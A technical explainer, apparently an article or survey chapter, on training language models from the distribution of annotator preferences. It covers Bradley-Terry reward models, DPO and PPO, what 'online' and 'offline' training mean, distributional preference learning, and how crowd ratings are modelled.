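# Training language models on the distribution of annotator preferences, online and offline

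## How models learn from annotators, and what online and offline mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to adjust a large language model so that people prefer its responses. Annotators, usually paid contractors, compare responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each response a numerical score. The language model then learns to produce responses with higher scores. Annotators often disagree, but the standard method gives each response a single score. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that represent the disagreement as a distribution. Some of these methods train the language model on responses it generates during training (online training), while others use only a fixed set of responses and judgments (offline training). How much the distributional methods depend on online training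 is hard to determine without defining terms, because "distributional" and "online" each have several meanings in the literature.

### From a pair of responses to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the pipeline that most later work assumes. A team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

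Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A. Setting the left side to 0.6 and solving gives a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. A 90/10 split gives a gap of 2.197, and an even split gives zero. Only the gap matters. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted their scores until the demonstrations averaged zero.

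Training fits the gap by maximum likelihood. Each judgment, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. If A gets 60 of 100 votes, the total loss is lowest when the model gives A a 0.6 probability of winning. Training therefore preserves the split if the dataset keeps every vote. If the dataset keeps only the majority's verdict, A always wins, and increasing the gap always lowers the loss, however large the gap becomes.

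The same gap can have different causes. It is 0.405 if sixty people would always choose A and forty would always choose B, and also if a hundred people would each choose A six times in ten. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model. The annotator's identity is the clearest example, since developers usually pool judgments anonymously. Another is the instructions, when some annotators judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. Fitting one Bradley-Terry score treats all of this as noise around a shared preference.

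Annotators often disagree, even when they are carefully managed. Ouyang and colleagues used contractors who had passed a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and let them ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

### From scores to a trained policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response and then samples one. In reinforcement learning the word for such a thing is a policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. Training changes the probabilities. Chasing the score alone would carry the policy off to strange responses where the reward model is no longer accurate, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for departing from a fixed starting model, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

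$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

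where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best policy is the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$.

If annotators are again split 60/40 between A and B, and the reference model is equally likely to produce either, the trained policy's odds of producing A over B are $\exp(0.405/\beta)$. The policy produces A 60% of the time with $\beta=1$, 69% with $\beta=0.5$, and 98% with $\beta=0.1$. It matches the annotators' split only for particular combinations of $\beta$ and the reference model. A small $\beta$ leads to what later work calls preference collapse, in which the policy gives nearly all its probability to the majority's choice even though annotators are divided.

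Proximal policy optimization (PPO) approaches this optimum by trial and error. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and each response's reward is its score from the reward model minus the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect at each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round.

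Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

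$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Minimising the DPO loss over stored pairs raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with larger steps where the policy ranks the pair wrongly. The policy generates no responses during training. On the 60/40 example, an exactly fitted DPO policy with $\beta=0.1$ also produces A 98% of the time. The objective causes this narrowing, so switching from PPO to DPO, or from online to offline training, does not by itself remove it.

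*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses (64 in that work), and "group" in the name refers to these responses, not to groups of people. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

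### Two distributions and three kinds of pluralism

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the hypothetical question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. If 100 such residents use a scale from 1 to 5 to rate a response that argues for broad expansion, the 50 supporters might give it 5, the 30 who want exemptions might give it 3, and the 20 who want to keep current access might give it 1. These ratings form the response's score distribution, which has a mean of 3.6. A bland response that 60 people rate 4 and 40 people rate 3 has the same mean, so a reward model that outputs only the mean cannot distinguish the two.

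The output distribution is a property of the policy. Put the question to the model a thousand times and count how often it argues for each position. The counts might come out near 500, 300 and 200, or the model might argue for broad expansion every time. A reward model can predict the score distribution perfectly while the policy that trains on its mean gives one answer forever. Conversely, a policy can reproduce the 50/30/20 shares by imitating survey answers, with no model of how anyone would score anything. Evidence about one distribution is therefore not evidence about the other. (Some papers use "distributional" for the rewards of many sampled responses, with no reference to annotators, as *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* does.)

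Researchers were modelling disagreement among labellers before the current wave of work on reward models. Jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) models individual labellers separately, as members of a jury. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) builds on that idea by adding an explicit welfare function that combines the jurors' scores. A single parameter moves the function from the plain average to the score of the worst-off juror.

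The same roadmap defines three things that a model might do with disagreement:

- A *distributionally pluralistic* model is as likely to give each response as a stated population is. On the street question, its answers would split 50/30/20.
- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it.
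- A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects a perspective on request, such as that of residents with limited mobility.

Only distributional pluralism sets a target for the output distribution. A policy could give the same survey of opinions every time and still be Overton-pluralistic. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to cover several views, but success at this would not show that the model matches how common each view is in any population.

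Matching proportions is not always a good idea. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants the model to repeat it in half its answers. Sorensen and colleagues add that a proportional model will also produce harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, and that someone has to choose which population to match. Matching the overall rate can also hide errors about groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses the two. The overall rate is 0.5 for both people and model, although the model is off by 0.6 for each group.

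In early 2024 Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training procedure that aimed explicitly at distributional pluralism, and they had some evidence that ordinary training reduces it. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice surveys with people's answers, before and after the models were aligned, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. For US respondents on an international opinion survey, the distance rose after alignment from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For GPT-3 it changed little, from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a personality questionnaire GPT-3 came closer to the human answers. The aligned models had gone through various kinds of fine-tuning, so the comparison can't establish whether reinforcement learning caused the changes.

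### Three things called "online"

The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" and "offline" have no unified definition in this field. The terms are ambiguous because RLHF uses two streams of data, responses and judgments, and either can be collected during training or reused from earlier.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) call training online if the responses come from the current policy. They compared online and offline training with the same loss function, changing only the source of the responses. The offline version took responses from a fixed dataset, while the online version sampled them from the policy and used a learned preference model to pick the winners. That preference model was trained on the same fixed dataset, so the online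 version used no additional human judgments. *DeepSeekMath* uses the same definition and classifies DPO as offline and PPO and GRPO as online.

DPO can also run online. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which the current policy generates two responses, another language model chooses between them, and the DPO loss is applied to that pair. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that many so-called online variants are only partially online because they collect data in batches after each model update.

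Other authors call a method "online" only if it collects new judgments. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), offline RLHF uses only a preference dataset collected beforehand, while online RLHF can gather more preferences during training. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) likewise classifies methods by how they acquire the reward model's data. The best-known practical case is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They acknowledged that calling this "online" was unconventional, since they retrained from scratch each time instead of updating one model. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), such projects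 typically repeated the cycle about once a week.

The two usages conflict, even between papers from Google DeepMind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls its baseline offline RLHF because it collects all its judgments on the initial model's responses. But after fitting a reward model to those judgments, the baseline trains the policy on pairs that the current policy generates, which is online training by the definition of Tang and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues use "online RLHF" for gathering a new batch of judgments after every policy update. Their best version, which also seeks out informative comparisons, matched the baseline's performance at 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. However, the labels came from a simulator, in which a larger reward model gave each response one score and choices were drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula. Every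 simulated annotator had the same underlying preferences, so the result gives no information about annotators with lasting disagreements.

A third usage concerns products that learn from their users. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Deploying an updated model and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The company later applied a similar loop to its coding agent, Composer, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report new versions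 as often as every five hours. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) instead trains on a fixed collection of users' conversations and leaves a continually updated model to future work.

The clearest convention is to call training online when the current policy generates the responses, and to state separately whether people supply new judgments. Standard PPO is online by that convention, but not by either of the other usages. In the PPO stage of Ouyang and colleagues' work, the policy wrote responses to 31,000 unlabeled prompts, and a fixed reward model scored them. Contractors made no new judgments for these updates, and the model received no feedback from users. The team could repeat the whole cycle with comparisons of the newest policy's responses, and did so to some extent, but most of its comparisons came from the earlier supervised models. Updating the reward model during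 training does not have to involve people either. In one experiment, *DeepSeekMath* kept retraining its reward model on the policy's latest samples, labeling them by checking whether the mathematical answers were correct.

A PPO run can sample a million new responses and score them all with the reward model, but it adds no opinions to those the annotators gave beforehand. If the annotators disagreed and the reward model merged their opinions into one number per response, more sampling will not recover the separate opinions.

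## December 2023: a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores

Standard training merges annotators' opinions into one score, but developers rarely choose the rule for merging them. In December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry loss follows a voting rule called the Borda count. They also proposed distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. They fitted their reward models to fixed sets of comparisons and trained no policy, so the method itself does not depend on online training.

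### The voting rule inside the Bradley-Terry loss

The analysis starts by giving each judgment a second input besides the response. Write $u(y,z)$ for the utility of response $y$, meaning how much the person judging it values it, where $z$ is the hidden context. Besides the annotator's identity and instructions, Siththaranjan and colleagues let $z$ cover facts that the annotator can see and the model can't, and passing errors of judgment. Once $z$ is fixed, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, and ties split evenly. The dataset does not record $z$, so the reward model can learn only how often A beats B across all contexts:

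$$p(A,B)=\Pr_z\big[u(A,z)>u(B,z)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_z\big[u(A,z)=u(B,z)\big].$$

The Borda count of a response is its average win rate against all $n$ candidate responses to the same prompt, counting the comparison with itself as a tie:

$$\mathrm{BC}(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{B}p(A,B).$$

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted the equivalent election rule in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them.

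The theorem is that Bradley-Terry training puts responses in the order of their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to any one score helps, which yields one equation per response:

$$\sum_{B}\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\sum_{B}p(A,B).$$

The left side is the total win rate that the reward model predicts for A, and the right side is $n$ times A's Borda count. The predicted total is the same strictly increasing function of the score for every response, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

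Halpern and colleagues recount that Bradley and Terry knew this equation, as did the mathematician Ernst Zermelo before them, but they assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula generated the choices. The theorem drops that assumption and holds for any mixture of annotators. It still requires unlimited comparisons, pairs that cover the candidates evenly, and a score for each response that can be set independently of the others. Real reward models violate the last condition because one neural network scores every response with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a case, with scores that are linear in fixed features, where training ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The loss therefore targets the Borda count, but a real reward model can fail to match it.

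The rule also applies to DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ in a DPO-trained policy ranks responses by Borda count.

### Where the ranking departs from average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer trains it on feedback from users, most of whom come from high-income families. One response includes information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and another uses the space for something else. The original example has no numbers, so suppose that, compared with leaving the information out, including it is worth 10 to the 20% of students who could get the grant and −1 to the other 80%. The average utility of including it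 is then $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=+1.2$.

In comparisons, however, the response that leaves the information out wins 80% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.65 for that response and 0.35 for the one that includes the information, and the Bradley-Terry score gap is $\ln 4=1.386$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to give either response, the trained policy mentions the grant about once in a million responses. Raising the benefit from 10 to 1,000 would change none of these figures, because a comparison records which response a student prefers but not by how much.

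With only two responses, this is just majority rule. With three or more, the Borda count can depart from majority rule as well. The proof of that point uses a population like this one, where each cell gives the utility of a response to a group:

| Share of annotators | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
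| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, which matches the order of average utility. But Bradley-Terry training gives B the highest score, because B beats C by 90% to 10% while A beats C by only 60% to 40%. Without C, A comes first again, with 0.55 against 0.45. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other responses annotators saw. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters particularly for language models, because they tend to generate many paraphrases of the same answer. Each extra paraphrase of C would help B further, even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed.

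Developers who keep only the majority verdict on each pair get a different rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win and would put A first here. But in the Pell Grant example, it would discard even the evidence that 20% of students wanted the information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count ignores how strong a preference is. It replaces each annotator's utility for a response with the response's percentile among all the candidates, so that the favourite gets nearly 1 and the least favourite nearly 0, then averages these percentiles over annotators. If a student whose college place depends on a grant and a student with only a mild preference for the grant both rank the same response first, their preferences for it count equally. This can also be a safeguard, since a rule that gave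 full weight to intensity would favour whoever held the most extreme views.

Each utility can be written as the response's average utility plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and if small differences between them can occur in both directions. Normally distributed errors of judgment would meet these conditions. The Pell Grant example does not, because students' utilities vary far more for one response than for the other.

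Better training on the same data cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose everybody values response A at 0. In one population, half of the annotators value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A is better. Comparisons split 50/50 in both populations, so any deterministic method must give the same ranking for both and be wrong about one of them. The proof assumes that annotators always choose the response they value more, but Halpern and colleagues show that the problem remains when choices are somewhat random, unless the chance of choosing a response is a linear function of the utility difference.

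Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how costly the missing information can be. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each annotator follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula in which a constant $\eta$ multiplies the utility difference. They measure the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers. If each annotator supplies one comparison, every method has some population for which this ratio is at least

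$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

At $\eta=5$, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time, and the bound is 2.53. Even the best method can then achieve only about 40% of the utility possible with full information. When $\eta$ is large, choosing the Borda winner has a worst-case ratio of at least about $\eta$, twice the ratio that no method can avoid. Losses on an ordinary set of prompts may be much smaller than in these worst cases.

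The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-response population above, A's supporters prefer B to C. If slightly more than a sixth of them claim the opposite, B's average win rate falls below A's and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this as a known property of the Borda rule but don't test it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) later studied the problem for methods that learn a separate reward for each labeller. They show that one strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. With $k$ labellers, a method that removes every incentive to lie can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best average utility. They assume that labellers care about the final policy and know how to influence it, which fits an organised group of users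 better than a contractor judging isolated pairs.

### Two ways to output a distribution

Distributional preference learning is meant first to detect where hidden context affects judgments, and it doesn't try to recover average utility. For each response, the reward model outputs a probability distribution intended to match the spread of $u(y,z)$ as $z$ varies. This spread differs from the uncertainty of a model trained on too little data. Collecting more comparisons reduces that uncertainty but doesn't remove a real division among annotators.

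One version, the mean-and-variance model, outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ and treats the score as normally distributed. To predict a comparison, it calculates the probability that a draw from the winner's distribution exceeds a draw from the loser's. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_w)-\mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_w)^2+\sigma(y_l)^2}}\right),$$

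where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. If the winner's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted win rate is 76%. If one of the standard deviations rises to 3, the prediction drops to 62%. The model can thus explain a near-even vote by a small gap in means or by a large spread, though comparisons alone do not determine the two uniquely, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

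The categorical model instead spreads probability over fixed values $s_1<\dots<s_n$. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If $q_i(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ has score $s_i$, the loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}q_i(y_w)\,q_j(y_l)\,c_{ij},\qquad c_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & s_i>s_j\\ \tfrac12 & s_i=s_j\\ 0 & s_i<s_j.\end{cases}$$

This form can represent two opposed groups of annotators by putting half the probability at each end of the scale, which a normal distribution cannot do. To stabilise training, the team added a small bonus for spreading the probability out, so some of the spread the model learns comes from the bonus rather than from the annotators.

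Either version gives a summary of how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, by analogy with the $r^2$ of ordinary regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean score across responses, and the second term of the denominator is the average variance within a response. If these are 4 and 1, $r^2$ is 0.8, and under the model 20% of the variation in scores comes from hidden context. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant leaves $r^2$ unchanged.

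The team first tried both versions on an artificial problem with a known answer. Each alternative is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is $a$. From 0.8 upward, its utility is either $2a$ or zero, with equal probability, depending on the hidden context. The average utility is therefore $a$ everywhere, and the best alternative on average is 1. The Borda count rises to 0.9 just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45. At 1 it is only 0.55, lower than the 0.6 at 0.5. Standard training reproduced this drop. The distributional models assigned high variance above 0.8, where utility depends on the hidden context. In a talk that month, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described the categorical model's output in that region as split between the highest and lowest scores, which is close to the truth.

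### One annotator makes both judgments

Both losses draw the winner's and loser's scores independently, as if different annotators had scored the two responses. In the data, one annotator compares both, so the same $z$ affects both utilities. This simplification matters when interpreting the learned distributions.

Suppose half the annotators are generous, scoring A at 10 and B at 9, and the other half are strict, scoring A at 2 and B at 1. Everyone prefers A. But if the scores for A and B are drawn independently from the true distributions, a quarter of the draws pair a strict annotator's 2 for A with a generous annotator's 9 for B, so the predicted win rate for A is only 75%. To fit the unanimous preference, the reward model has to learn distributions that are narrower or further apart than the true ones.

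The simplification also hides how people's opinions of different responses are correlated. Suppose half of one population values A at 10 and B at 0, and the other half does the reverse, while in a second population half value both responses at 10 and half value both at 0. Each response has the same score distribution in both populations, and comparisons between A and B split evenly. Yet an assistant that offered both responses would satisfy everyone in the first population and only half the people in the second. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) makes the related criticism that distributional preference learning detects high variance but has no mechanism to recover the individual reward functions behind it.

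Pairwise data would not support a much better model of these connections. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies normally distributed scores that can be correlated across responses. It proves that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise win rates, even with unlimited data, but that asking annotators to pick the best of three responses does identify the pattern. For example, suppose the scores of three responses have equal means and variances, so each response wins half of its pairwise comparisons. If the scores are independent, each response is picked as the best of the three a third of the time. If two of the responses are near copies that each annotator scores almost identically, the third is picked about half the time.

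Some evidence suggests that the original mean-and-variance loss also performs poorly on data from real groups of annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares it with a version that includes a correlation between the two scores, estimated from how many annotators called the pair a tie. On MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, the original loss predicted annotators' choices with an accuracy of 0.533, little better than guessing, while the new version reached 0.664. But the new version also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, which the original loss ignores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the correlation.

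### The test on helpful and harmless responses

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project on a helpful and harmless assistant. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. When a reward model is trained on both parts, the objective is hidden context because the model's input doesn't include which one the annotator used.

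Reward models could initially infer the objective from the prompt, because prompts in the harmlessness part of the dataset mostly tried to elicit bad behaviour and those in the helpfulness part mostly did not. To hide the objective better, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged pairs by their original objective, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. The researchers therefore partly created the conflict in the resulting data themselves, and GPT-3.5 supplied many of the judgments.

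They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a reward model. With the mean-and-variance form, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combination. With the categorical form, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both cases $r^2$ fell when the objectives were mixed, as it should. But the values are not comparable between the two forms, since 0.53 was the result for mixed objectives in one and for a single objective in the other. A developer who calculated $r^2$ for one new dataset would therefore have no threshold for deciding that hidden context was present. The measure can still be used to compare datasets under the same model.

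In the other half of the experiment, the team tested whether the distributions could make a reward model safer. The test set had 187 pairs of chatbot responses to prompts written to get around safety training, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The harmful response was usually more "helpful" in the narrow sense that it did what the user asked. The team counted how often each reward model ranked the harmful response higher, and separately measured how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

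| Labels used in training | Score used for ranking | Harmful ranked above safe | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance: mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance: 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical: mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
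| Both | Categorical: 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 1% quantile is the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. Ranking by it is risk-averse, because a response ranks high only if its score is acceptable in nearly every context. For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile equals the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful response with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 has a 1% quantile of −2.65. A safe one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a 1% quantile of −0.16, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

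With this rule, the categorical model made errors on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. The improvement came entirely from using the quantile, since both distributional models made more errors than the standard one when responses were ranked by mean score. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) later reported results for a different approach, which learns a set of reward functions. That approach had an error rate of 17.6% when ranking by the average of the set and 15.0% when ranking by the 10th percentile, which is only three more errors than the categorical model made with the quantile.

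Low quantiles worked here, but they do not generally solve the problem shown by the Borda theorem. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, but it can change the quantiles. If utilities in the Pell Grant example are measured from the response without the information, leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone and including it is worth −1 at the 1% quantile, so the risk-averse rule leaves it out, as the Borda count does. If they are measured from the response with the information, leaving it out is worth +1 to most students and −10 to the rest, so the same rule includes it, even though students make the same comparisons in both cases. In the HH-RLHF test, the harmful responses got the wider distributions, but this is an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee for other disputes.

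The experiment also did not involve disagreement between people. The hidden context was which of two objectives each label followed, and the team did not use annotators' identities. A direct conflict between two objectives is easier to detect than differences of degree among hundreds of annotators on many subjects. Hadfield-Menell said the method was mainly useful for detection, and that high variance should lead developers to re-examine their data and perhaps represent more of the missing context.

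Ranking 187 prepared pairs is also only a proxy for what a policy would do, since training could lead it to produce responses unlike any in the test. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a policy with a risk-averse reward. His reward model learned from numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as comparisons. It estimated a series of quantiles for each quality and combined them with weights that depended on the prompt. The policy's reward was the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted scores $r$, rather than a single low quantile. A larger $\lambda$ penalises low scores more heavily. With $\lambda=1$, a response that is certain to score 0 gets −1, while one that is equally likely to score 2 or −2 gets −3.76, although their mean scores are equal. The resulting policy produced fewer extremely negative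 responses than one trained on the mean score.

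## February 2024: predicting a crowd's ratings and training with reinforcement learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues inferred score distributions from comparisons but trained no policy on them. Two months later, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used ratings instead in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*. Their Distributional Preference Reward Model predicts how a crowd's ratings of a response would divide among six categories, and PPO then trains a policy on the average of that prediction. The training is online because the policy generates the responses, but nobody supplies new judgments while it runs. The reward model captures the crowd's disagreement, but this information is mostly lost when PPO receives only the average. The standard objective then tends to amplify any lead that the more popular response has.

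### Six categories and a running average

Annotators in this scheme rate one response at a time. Each rating combines a judgment of helpfulness with one of harmlessness, and each combination has a fixed reward.

| Category | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| 2 | Neutral helpful, harmless | 0.5 |
| 3 | Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| 4 | Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| 5 | Neutral helpful, harmful | −1.5 |
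| 6 | Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

"Neutral helpful" means the response gives the necessary information but little else of value. If eight of ten annotators choose category 1 and two choose category 2, the crowd's directly observed score distribution for that response is [0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0].

Ratings record how strongly annotators like or dislike a response, which comparisons don't. Suppose 60% of annotators put response A in category 1 and 40% put it in category 6, while everyone puts response B in category 2. Most people prefer A, so a Bradley-Terry model of this pair would rank A first. But A's average reward is −0.6 and B's is 0.5, because the strong objections to A lower its average. Li and colleagues state that a response favoured by a larger share of the population gets a higher reward. This example contradicts that statement if "favoured" means preferred by a majority, though their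 proof defines it through the average reward. Responses are ranked by average utility on a scale that the developers chose, so the ranking of A and B depends on how bad the developers consider category 6.

New ratings enter through what Li and colleagues call a Bayesian updater. If $N$ annotators have rated a response and a share $s_j$ of them chose category $j$, one more rating changes the share to

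$$s_j'=\frac{N s_j+v_j}{N+1},$$

where $v_j$ is 1 for the category that the new annotator chose and 0 for the others. An eleventh rating in category 3 turns the distribution above into [0.727, 0.182, 0.091, 0, 0, 0]. The arithmetic is a running average. Li and colleagues also intend it for people who change their minds, but the formula adds the new rating without removing the old one, so such a person counts twice.

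The last step before training is to smooth unanimous distributions, changing [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] to [0.999, 0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0], so that the reward model does not learn absolute certainty. Li and colleagues move the removed probability only to the next most likely category. Ordinary label smoothing, a technique from image classification, would spread it over all the categories, as if a few annotators had rated a harmless response harmful.

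### A loss that measures distance between categories

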